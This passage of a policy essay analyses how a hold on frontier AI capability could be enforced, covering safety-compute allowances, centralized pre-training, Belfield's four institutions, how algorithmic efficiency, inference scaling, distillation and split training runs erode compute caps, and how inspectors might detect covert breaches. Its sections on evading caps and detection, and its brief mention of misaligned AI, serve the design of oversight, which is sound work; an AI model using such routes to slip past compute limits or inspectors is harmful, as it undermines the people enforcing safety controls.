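The broad definition makes cheating harder but may discourage useful research. Under the cap, an hour of chip time for the error-finding tool counts as much toward the company's allowance as an hour spent training a better model. A company in a competitive market would often choose the training. Casper and colleagues say that standards for counting compute should avoid discouraging responsible risk mitigation, but a strict reading of the broad definition would discourage it. A narrower definition would protect the safety work but give companies more room to relabel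 capabilities R&D. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which raises the same question of what should count as safety work. Because the wait is voluntary, Anthropic can decide what to exempt.

The August proposal is meant to avoid drawing the line. Companies would have to publish what they do with the safety compute, and the auditor would mainly check that they did so. A company would have little reason to use this compute to improve its models, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

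This argument is weaker than it first appears. A company that must devote 25% of its compute to published research gives up that compute whichever project it chooses. It might well prefer a project that would improve everybody's models to one that would only make them safer, because it would have a better product to sell, even with no advantage over its rivals. Publication does remove the incentive to use safety compute to get ahead, and the desire to get ahead is the main thing that drives a race.

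Publication may also make the safety research less useful. Researchers learn most about a frontier model by working with the actual model and code. A company that has to publish everything may give them older or simpler versions to protect its secrets. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies get prior approval to withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies published any progress on capabilities.

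The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. It would adjust the rules until the research seemed to improve safety without improving capabilities too much, then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%. Alternatively, auditors could check that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using the results in its best models. That would let companies keep more secrets, but someone would again have to decide what counts as safety research.

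How much safety research improves capabilities could matter more than the cap itself. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that the 25% of compute set aside for safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% for capabilities R&D would. Adding the 5% that companies may openly use for capabilities R&D gives an effective total of 10%. If safety research were half as productive for capabilities as capabilities R&D, the total would be 17.5%, above the 15% cap.

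The consequences for a hold are more serious, because anyone can use published improvements, including developers in China and any covert project. A hold that allows safety research would need auditors to stop some projects before they began, not just ensure that the results were public. The director of a single national project would have to make the same judgements, but could do so with full knowledge of the work and without worrying about which company benefited.

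### Waiting for a threshold

Lifland distinguishes unconditional limits, such as a cap that always applies, from conditional ones, which apply only when something specific happens. IFP's version of pacing is conditional because it would reallocate a company's resources only after the company crossed a threshold.

IFP wants policies that have few downsides if automated research turns out to be less dangerous than people fear, and that don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies. It argues that specific thresholds could help people with different expectations compromise. Someone who thinks AI will never automate most research can agree to a strict rule that takes effect if it does, because they expect the rule never to apply.

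IFP says that AI might still improve much faster under its version than it does today, so the proposal is not a capability hold. IFP is concerned about a period in which AI makes a jump every week or every day as large as the one Anthropic's Claude Mythos made in cybersecurity. A government could turn the idea into a hold by setting the threshold at the Automated Coder and ending all capabilities R&D beyond it, but IFP proposes neither.

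Waiting for a threshold avoids slowing down too early but risks acting too late. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to respond if progress stayed exponential. Once the threshold had passed, they would have too little time to build a logging system, train auditors and settle what counts as capabilities R&D. A government that preferred the conditional approach would still need to require disclosures in advance. Two-week reports would also show how quickly companies were moving compute into capabilities R&D, which could help to set the threshold.

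IFP would encourage the reallocation with incentives, which would need to be very strong. A company that had just automated its research might expect to overtake all its competitors within months, so a tax break for serving more customers would probably not change its plans. A mandatory cap that took effect at the threshold would be more dependable, and the same audits could enforce it.

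## Centralizing only part of AI development

A cap on capabilities R&D leaves the dangerous work inside each company and relies on auditors to distinguish it from other work. A middle position would move the dangerous work, which a hold has to control, into one organization and leave the rest to competing companies. A single order could then stop progress at the frontier, as it could after a merger, but customers would still have a choice of suppliers. This depends on being able to separate the dangerous work cleanly from the rest.

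### One body for pre-training

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous amount of text, and software adjusts its weights to improve the predictions. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but isn't very good at following instructions. In post-training, the developer might fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. For the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, post-training enhancements also include changes in how people use a finished model.

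In its essay on a single Western project, Forethought suggests that such a project could do only pre-training and safety testing. A comment under the essay describes a more detailed version, in which only the project could increase the effective compute used in pre-training (compute adjusted for better methods). The project would also test models for catastrophic risks and do whatever post-training these two jobs required, but it couldn't sell AI services. More than five companies would adapt its models, build products around them, check that they were safe for particular uses, and sell access.

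The project could hold capability steady by not starting a larger pre-training run. No company would fall behind its competitors, because they would all be working from the same models. The ban on selling would stop the project from charging customers monopoly prices or spending the profits on political lobbying. But somebody would have to fund the project, and public money would probably work better during a hold than charging companies a fee for each new model.

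Sharing one base model may also reduce the number of chances to produce a misaligned AI. Another commenter compares each AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains some misaligned AIs. If five independent projects each had a 5% chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one would be about 23%. A co-author of the essay replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. With a shared base model, any fault that the safety tests missed could reach every company's products.

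The bigger problem for a hold is that the project could use its own AI internally to build a better one, even if it were banned from selling services. The commenter would allow it to train agents for AI research, so it could have an Automated Coder, the largest pre-training cluster and no competitors. Someone outside the project would have to enforce the hold on it.

The commenter accepts that it is unclear whether anyone could robustly limit the project's power in this way. Forethought is sceptical of such limits in general. Companies sell good products cheaply to survive, whereas a project bound by policy will do so only until the policy changes.

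### When new ability comes from later training

The scheme also assumes that whoever controls pre-training controls how capable AI becomes. That assumption is weaker than it was, because developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training. Some researchers also think pre-training is running short of good data, though others disagree.

Suppose the project supplied a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilization, a company with 10,000 H100s could put another 10^25 FLOP into post-training in 29 days. It's hard to say how much more capable the model would become, but five companies could race each other to improve it through post-training even while the project kept its promise not to do any more pre-training.

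One fix is to limit how much post-training the companies may do, as the MIRI draft does for existing models. Inspectors would then have to watch every company's chips, so the project would save them little work. Alternatively, the project could keep the weights on its own machines, let companies fine-tune and use the models remotely, and refuse any training job that looked dangerous. But it would then have to run the models for all the companies' customers, and the companies would be closer to resellers.

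The project could also take over all large-scale reinforcement learning. This seems the most natural fix, since a hold is meant to limit how capable a model becomes, whichever stage of training adds the capability. Companies could still do light fine-tuning and write the software that connects a model to other tools. That software can make a model more useful without changing its weights, so the hold would still have a small gap. The revised scheme could probably work, but it would be much closer to a full merger than the original scheme.

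### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge combines a central developer with outside enforcement. He describes four institutions:

- **Domestic regulation.** Companies notify their government before a frontier training run, and might later need its approval. Auditors check how the largest data centres are used, and regulators can block the release of a model.
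- **An International AI Agency.** This body sets common standards, monitors whether developers meet them and helps spread the benefits of AI. It might eventually inspect data centres.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Members refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to any country that the agency hasn't found compliant.
- **An allied public-private partnership.** The US, its allies and the leading companies jointly carry out frontier training runs at heavily protected sites.

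The partnership builds AI, and the other institutions enforce the rules. A national regulator can halt a training run, the agency checks that each country's rules are working, and the chip agreement gives countries a reason to comply. These institutions could still bind separate companies if there were no partnership. The partnership alone would just be a very large developer that others might try to overtake.

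Belfield wants governments to be confident that frontier AI is safe and secure, but he doesn't propose a capability hold. He expects the partnership to keep training larger models. The partnership would start with a pilot and commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips for it. If the pilot went well, participants would decide every year or two whether to fund a larger cluster. This could make a hold easier to start, because participants could stop scaling up by declining to fund the next cluster.

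Companies could use the partnership's models through a central service, or licensed firms in each country could receive the weights and adapt them. Belfield compares the second arrangement to an enrichment plant that sends uranium to power stations. Someone would have to monitor the firms to make sure they didn't copy the weights or fine-tune a model to give it dangerous abilities. Monitoring could address the post-training problem, but only if the monitors can recognize dangerous fine-tuning.

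If the partnership succeeded, Belfield proposes bringing the remaining private projects into it without banning them. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, or perhaps only, to the partnership. After training a model on them, the partnership could sell the chips to licensed firms and move on to the next generation. Private developers could join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt models the partnership supplied.

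Getting the best chips first would keep the partnership ahead, but it wouldn't hold capability at a fixed level. During a hold, the partnership would stop advancing while private firms continued to collect its old chips. A firm with twice as many chips, each half as fast, has the same total computing power, so it could eventually train a model beyond the permitted level unless a regulator stopped it. The chip agreement has a similar weakness. Belfield's argument that stockpiling is difficult depends on new chips quickly making old ones obsolete, and old chips stay useful for longer when the frontier isn't moving.

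The timetable is also a poor fit for a hold in the next few years, because Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency, his template for the inspectors, began in 1957 and didn't have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. He also thinks the AI agency would probably start without China. Domestic regulation is the part most likely to be ready in time, and it doesn't require a central developer.

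### Private chips in inspected data centres

Strict compute governance can partly centralize AI development without creating a new developer. Under the MIRI draft and Plan A, companies would still own their chips and models but lose much of their control over the hardware. According to *Introducing Plan A*, guards at the plan's data centres would search people for USB drives on the way in and out.

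The companies would be roughly like a firm that owns a nuclear power station. The firm keeps the profits and chooses its suppliers, but it can't run the reactor however it likes.

Another comment on Forethought's essay mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that falls between shared rules and a shared project. A coalition would coordinate the development of several AGIs, for instance by training them at the same time on separate clusters. This would keep any member from getting far ahead, and no single organization would have the only advanced AI. To pause development, the members would also have to agree to stop at the same point.

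### Consolidation in all but name

The commenter who proposed the urn comparison thinks very demanding regulation is already centralization, because a central authority decides who may train which models, when and by what methods. One of the essay's authors disagreed. Forethought calls development centralized only when a single project does all the pre-training, since that gives one organization sole control of the technology. Even very strict rules that several companies must meet before training don't give one organization that control.

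Forethought's distinction seems right for the most part, but counting pre-training projects can miss the ways a government might create a monopoly without a merger. It could require licences and grant only one, or control who gets the chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The report suggests this might amount to a de facto ban on frontier training outside a government project. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as mainly requiring companies to fill government orders first. Even on his reading, a large enough order for chips could leave very few for anyone else.

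A better test is whether the authority can only refuse permission or can also decide what gets built and who builds it. A regulator that refuses every dangerous training run has a lot of power but no model of its own. Once it chooses the one organization that may continue, or directs the companies' research, it has in effect created a single project. The table compares the main arrangements. Some entries are inferences, because few of the proposals specify every detail.

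| Arrangement | Who owns the models | Who controls the chips | Who can authorize more capability | What remains competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Companies | Companies own them, but inspectors must approve large runs | The US and China together | Prices, products and specialized AI |
| Plan A | Companies, which must publish their algorithms | Companies own them, in sites that both governments audit | The US and China together | New models below the ceiling, and products |
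| Pre-training project | The project owns the base models | The project for pre-training, companies for adapting and selling models | The project, unless an outside body can overrule it | Adapting models, prices and products |
| Belfield's partnership | The partnership, though licensed firms may hold copies | The partnership gets the newest chips first | Mainly the US government, subject to domestic regulation | Adapting models, smaller models and products |
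| Forethought's international project | The project | Members may buy chips, and founders have kill switches for the project's data centres | The project's members, with 52% of votes held by the US | The contract to build the models, smaller models and products |
| Full merger or nationalization | The merged company or the state | The project, with government support | The project's leaders or the government | Little at the frontier |

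The international project shows why it matters which decisions need approval. In Forethought's draft treaty, the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI but own the resulting models. Choosing the company and deciding when to deploy a model would each require a two-thirds majority. Starting a larger training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the US could apparently approve one with its own votes, as long as the run followed a safety policy that a two-thirds majority had accepted. Other founding members who disagreed might then have to use a kill switch to stop it, which is a drastic step. A treaty meant to limit capability should require broad agreement before such a run begins.

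Under the MIRI draft, a hold applies to every developer, so it doesn't by itself favor any one of them. One developer could become dominant when the authority makes an exception or lifts the hold. If the authority lets one company train the next model because it has the best safety record, that company could gain a lead that its competitors never close. Governments that want to keep the companies separate should agree in advance how several of them could resume, or how all of them would get access to a model that only one was allowed to train.

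## Whether a limit on compute is a limit on capability

A hold is meant to restrict what AI can do, but licences, special chips and audits restrict the compute that goes into it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. A rule that froze training compute at GPT-4.5's level would have allowed GPT-5.

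The main technical objection to enforcing a hold through compute is that a limit on compute may not limit capability. How serious this objection is depends on how fast training methods improve and whether they would improve as fast during a hold.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method can train an equally capable model with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled, and a run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve what previously took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also include gains from better training data.

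Suppose efficiency grows by a factor g every year and the law caps each run at C FLOP. After t years, the largest legal run has an effective compute of C × g^t. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap to C ÷ g^t. The size of that cut depends heavily on g, and the main published estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, which is about a threefold gain in efficiency per year. The 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. They used results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text, and fitted an equation that relates a model's error to its size and amount of training data, with extra terms that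 let both count for more as methods improved. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper that Ho also worked on, puts the figure at about 6. It combines many benchmarks into one capability score and assumes that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used the same methods throughout. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The range is 1 to 50, largely because k depends on only 12 models.

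MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimates. In it, Aaron Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to track how the minimum training compute needed to reach each of several capability levels fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. As a check, he compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute.

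Scher's individual estimates ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and the researcher Rohin Shah thought this suggested the method was unreliable. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Shah also argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that point but still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Their remaining disagreement was small. For one model, Scher predicted that the compute needed to match it would fall 20-fold in a year, and Shah's forecast implied about 13-fold.

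Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Its author, who contributed to some of them, guesses that efficiency grows about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. (*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also gives a figure of 10-fold a year, but for effective compute as a whole, which includes the growth from more and better chips.)

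### What a fixed cap would let through

The table applies these rates to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP on new models.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Time for effective compute to rise tenfold | Cap needed after one year to stand still | Cap needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 10^23 | 10^22 |
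| 16-fold | 10 months | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

Even at the slowest rate, effective compute would grow ninefold in two years if the regulator left the cap unchanged. At the fastest rate, to prevent any growth, the regulator would have to lower the cap within two years to an amount of computation that 16 H100s could perform in 12 hours. The MIRI draft would not require so few chips to be registered.

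A higher cap gives inspectors more time because they start by looking for much larger groups of chips. With threefold growth a year, matching a model that now takes 290,000 H100s to train (10^27 FLOP in 100 days) would take about 1,200 chips after five years and five after ten. With sixfold growth, it would take 37 chips after five years, halfway through the hardwired pause's intended length.

Governments would therefore have to monitor a growing share of the world's chips, or a large share from the start, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. *The Closing Window* argues that governing compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model.

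The Rosetta Stone paper also estimates how a fixed cap on training compute would affect capability. Its score for the best models has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Under the cap, better methods alone would still raise the score by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), so progress would slow by almost half. The paper links this score to the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. By its formula, that length would roughly triple each year under the cap, compared with 7.6-fold growth without it.

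### Catching up and moving ahead

All these projections assume that past rates of improvement would continue under a hold. The highest rates probably wouldn't apply to the frontier, because they measure how quickly developers catch up with models that already exist. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, often knows roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. During a hold, nobody has built a model above the permitted level, so a developer trying to exceed it has none of this help. Scher applies his 16- to 60-fold figures only to catching up. He adds that better methods could matter more at the frontier if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there, but he isn't sure that it does.

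Catch-up rates do matter for a cap set well below the frontier. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models, and the largest known in July 2025 was trained with about 400 times as much compute as the draft would allow for a new one. Training methods would have to improve enough to make up that difference before new models could do anything existing models can't. This would take between a year and a half and a little over two years at Scher's rates, or more than five years if efficiency tripled each year. The regulator would have at least that long to find out how fast methods were improving.

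The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models has no such margin, because that training starts with an already capable model. If the hold is meant to start soon, this limit may be the more important of the two.

### Ability that a limit on single runs misses

A developer can also make AI more capable without a larger training run. A well-written rule can easily cover some of these methods, but others are much harder to cover.

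Gains from reinforcement learning are among the easier ones for a compute cap to cover. Developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that on some mathematics and science benchmarks, the early reasoning models did as well as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute. A cap that counted only pre-training compute would miss this gain. A better rule would count all training compute, including the compute a model uses to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning.

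Developers can also use more compute for each answer a trained model gives, which is called inference scaling. Because this happens after training, a limit on training compute doesn't cover it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, warns that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. A company could then comply with the MIRI limit and still offer a model that performs like one trained with far more compute than the limit allows.

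Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, tested this worry on public benchmark results and estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to match the larger model's performance. The ratio was only 14 in the study's main example, where a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, or pieces of text, to match the score that a model with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. If the 25-fold rate held for each of the three factors of ten in Ord's example, the smaller model would need about 16,000 times as much inference, which is close to Ord's figure.

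But the rate doesn't seem to hold that far. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given inference budget. Smaller models also seemed to gain least on difficult tasks, where gains would matter most. On a difficult scientific programming benchmark, the larger of two OpenAI models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. Ord acknowledges these plateaus but says that companies are finding ways to use far more inference before they reach one. Ruiloba Portilla's study partly supports this, since the useful number of tokens has generally grown over time. The data are sparse, though, and the study didn't test letting a model make many attempts and keep the best one.

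Inference scaling still uses chips, so a limit on a company's total compute would partly cover it. Ord notes that if each copy of a model needs 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A company that reached the Automated Coder level through inference scaling would therefore have far fewer automated engineers than one that reached it through training. A hold would also have to specify how much inference a model is given when it is judged against the capability limit, because a model that is below the limit with little inference can exceed it with more.

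Distillation also weakens a cap on compute. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and gets much of its ability for much less compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The usual count of training FLOP includes only the small model, so the gain looks like a huge improvement in efficiency. Ordinary distillation makes catching up easier, as in Chinese developers' use of American models, but it doesn't take a developer beyond the model it copies.

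Repeated distillation might. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go:

1. The program began with a network that suggested moves and judged positions quickly.
2. It used extra inference to search many moves ahead, which made it a much stronger player than the network alone.
3. DeepMind trained the network to choose the moves that the search had found, so that it could play almost as well without searching.
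4. The improved network then guided a new and better search, and the cycle began again.

By Ord's count, the program went through about 1,160 cycles in 40 days. By the end it played far better than the best humans, and its network could play at a professional level without any search.

If this worked for language models, each cycle could be a small training run that complied with the cap. Ord doesn't know whether it would work, because nobody can automatically check most of what a language model writes, as they can the result of a game of Go. In October 2025 he had not seen a company do it successfully. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are now in place, mainly because inference has become much cheaper. The cost of running one standard set of tests fell about 73-fold a year by the study's median estimate, though other ways of averaging gave very different figures. A regulator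 could close this gap by adding up the compute from every cycle, including the inference that produced the training data, and counting the total against one limit. The company would have to keep records of where its training data came from, similar to the job logs that Dean and Larsen propose.

Spreading training over many sites makes the compute harder to count, though it doesn't increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. About 18 clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days if slow connections between them wasted no time, and each cluster would be too small to need registration. The law can define a run as all the training that goes into one model, wherever it takes place, but inspectors would still have to find the clusters. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) says that progress in this kind of training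 could become a significant challenge for any limit on large runs.

### Does finding better methods take compute?

Supporters of compute governance reply that researchers need chips to test ideas for better methods. If those tests have to be large, a cap on compute would also slow progress in methods, and the cap wouldn't have to fall as fast as the table suggests.

The best evidence that gains from better algorithms can depend on compute comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the previous decade. Most made little difference, and together the ones they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The large exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grew with the amount of compute used.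 It needed about 8 times less compute than the older design it replaced to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which takes more compute. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350 times.

Much of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms may come from one or two older methods whose benefits grew as developers bought more chips. If a law froze the size of training runs, those benefits would stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms. Developers would also find it harder to recognize a new method as important as the Transformer, since a method that is excellent at large scale can look ordinary in a small test.

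This is encouraging for a hold, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI notes that the team ran its experiments on the older design with less than 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better data and reinforcement learning. The Epoch AI author thinks better data probably explains more of the past year's progress than scale does, because capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

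*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that compute drives most progress at the frontier. In its data, frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods that all developers shared improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A single FLOP limit would therefore allow some companies to build much more capable models than others. A regulator would have to set the limit for the most efficient developer, which has good reason to keep its methods secret.

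Barnett estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could now perform in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 needed negligible compute. A cap of eight H100s per research group would still have allowed about half of the 36. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

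Barnett's figures and those of Gundlach and colleagues are easier to reconcile than they appear, because Barnett counts only the experiments in the original papers, not the failures that preceded them or the later work that confirmed the methods at scale. Inventing the Transformer took very little compute, but discovering how valuable it was took much more. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, written by a University of Chicago team and published by Epoch AI, found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Barnett also finds that the compute used to develop a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, the same as the MIRI limit for a whole new model.

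AI that does research could change this. If progress is limited by a shortage of good ideas, thousands of AI researchers might supply them without any more chips, but if it is limited by large experiments, they would mostly be waiting for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is true and got opposite results from two models. In the simpler model, extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute, but in the one that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly can. A more recent model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), deliberately leaves out these bottlenecks, so the question remains open.

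Whether a limit on compute also limits capability matters a lot for a hold at the Automated Coder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* says that if AI can keep improving through software alone, limits on hardware won't prevent it from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. A writer for Epoch AI thinks this is less likely than not, but still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. With that much progress, a developer could get as much from 10^22 FLOP as from 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, and no regulator could lower a cap that fast.

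### Capping research and testing the models

Allocation caps cover experiments as well as training runs, but they leave companies with more than enough compute to discover new methods. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could still use 150,000 of them for capabilities R&D, and Barnett's results suggest that eight chips have often been enough to invent something useful. The company would lose the ability to test many ideas at large scale, which should slow progress, perhaps considerably if Gundlach and colleagues are right.

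A government would need extremely strict limits to stop this research by rationing compute. Barnett's examples include a monthly budget of 10^21 FLOP for each research group or developer, about what a single H100 can perform in that time. Such a limit would also end most safety research on large models. It seems more practical to forbid certain kinds of research directly, as the MIRI draft does, and use limits on compute to make violations slower and easier to notice. Barnett likewise thinks caps would need support from other measures, such as laws.

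A regulator can also test the models and adjust the cap. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute thresholds may be most useful as an initial filter for choosing which models to evaluate more closely. Ord suggests relying more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. To hold capability at a permitted level, the regulator could test the strongest models trained under the current cap. If their scores approached that level, it would lower the cap before anyone trained the next models.

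Testing the models and changing the rule takes time, so the cap needs a margin. If the process took six months, effective compute would meanwhile grow 1.7-fold at threefold annual growth, 2.4-fold at sixfold growth and nearly 8-fold at 60-fold growth. A cap set at a third of the dangerous level would be safe at the two slower rates but not at the fastest. The regulator would also need to notice if progress sped up. In simulations, the method in the Rosetta Stone paper usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But when nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so a detection would justify starting an investigation but not cutting every company's compute.

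If a new method made models much more capable within the compute limit, tests would reveal this only after someone had trained such a model, and the regulator would then have to restrict the model itself. Tests also cover only the models that companies submit. A covert project wouldn't submit its models, so the regulator would have to infer how small its training run could be from what legal developers had achieved with theirs.

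### Whether one project does better

A single project could limit its models' capability directly instead of using compute as a proxy. The director could test a model at several points during training and stop when the model reached the permitted ability, regardless of how many FLOP the training had used. The director could also end research on more efficient methods without writing a legal definition of it. If a law banned that research at separate companies, they would have a reason to argue that a promising experiment fell just outside the ban. This is a real advantage of consolidation if methods are improving quickly.

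But the project can't stop other people from finding better methods. DeepSeek, a leading developer, had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, and took the rest from elsewhere. If half of such innovations need no more than eight H100s, universities and small companies could keep making them after every frontier developer had merged. Each one would reduce the number of chips an outsider needed to build a rival to the project.

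Plans for a single project face the same problem with compute limits as plans for separate companies, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes one international developer, with a cap on compute for everyone else. It acknowledges that the cap would need adjusting as algorithms improved, and that a threshold might become unworkable once advanced models were small and cheap to build. A government that merged the companies would have to lower the cap for outsiders on the same schedule as a government that licensed the companies separately.

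The project could slow that schedule somewhat by keeping its own methods secret. The Secret Sauce paper finds that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is specific to individual developers, and that technology may spread more slowly than is often assumed. Plan A would publish its algorithms, which would have the opposite effect. Secrecy doesn't require a merger, though, because licensed companies could show their methods only to inspectors, as they would under the MIRI draft.

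## Detecting violations by companies, foreign rivals and hidden projects

Each improvement in training methods reduces the number of chips a cheater needs, so a hold depends more on detection over time. A licensed company might secretly exceed the limit, a group might train AI on chips the authorities have lost track of, or a foreign government that never accepted the limit might catch up. Merging the frontier developers would help most against cheating inside companies and much less against hidden chips or foreign governments.

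### Companies under inspection

If each of five frontier developers independently has a 5% chance every year of exceeding the limit without anyone noticing, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With a single developer it is 5%. Over a ten-year hold, these figures rise to about 92% and 40%, so 5% a year would be a poor record with either five developers or one.

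This is probably the simplest argument for a merger, but it assumes that the merged project would be as honest, and as easy to catch, as one of the companies it replaced. Splitting the 5% in two helps test that assumption. For example, a developer might have a 25% chance of attempting a breach in a given year, and inspectors might miss one attempt in five. The table keeps the 25% fixed and varies who else might notice an attempt.

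| Arrangement | Chance that nobody catches an attempt | Chance of at least one undetected breach in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One project, inspectors only | 20% | 5% |
| Five companies, inspectors only | 20% | 23% |
| Five companies, where rivals and staff catch four fifths of what inspectors miss | 4% | 5% |
| One project, whose overseer orders half the attempts and conceals them | 60% | 15% |

With these invented inputs, rivals and staff would have to be as good as the inspectors at catching cheating for five companies to be about as safe as one project.

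AI companies probably aren't very good at detecting each other's violations. They can see a competitor's products, its chip purchases and whom it is hiring, and they sometimes recruit its staff. That should be enough to expose a company that sells a model more capable than the law allows. But if a company only used the model internally for research, its rivals would see very little evidence of it. Competitors also have a motive to make false accusations, and a company that suspects a rival of cheating may decide to cheat too, so one undetected breach could lead to several.

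Staff are better placed to reveal violations, because a large training run needs many people. The United Nations brief on verification lists whistleblower protections among its methods, since they let employees vouch for or contradict their employer's claims. Suppose 50 people know about an illegal run and each has a 3% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 78%, close to the four fifths in the table. If AI has done most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to 26%. This check would therefore weaken around the time it was needed for a hold at the Automated Coder level.

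Inspectors can make up for some of that by talking to staff directly. Under the AI Frontiers proposal, they would work alongside employees and question them about their projects. According to the article, this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That seems right for large runs, but less clearly so for many small experiments, where inspectors have to recognize what the work is for.

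The inspectors' mistakes may not be independent either. If all five companies use the same logging software and the auditors use the same tests, one blind spot could let all five cheat. The chance of at least one undetected breach would then be less than 23%, but a failure would be more likely to involve several companies.

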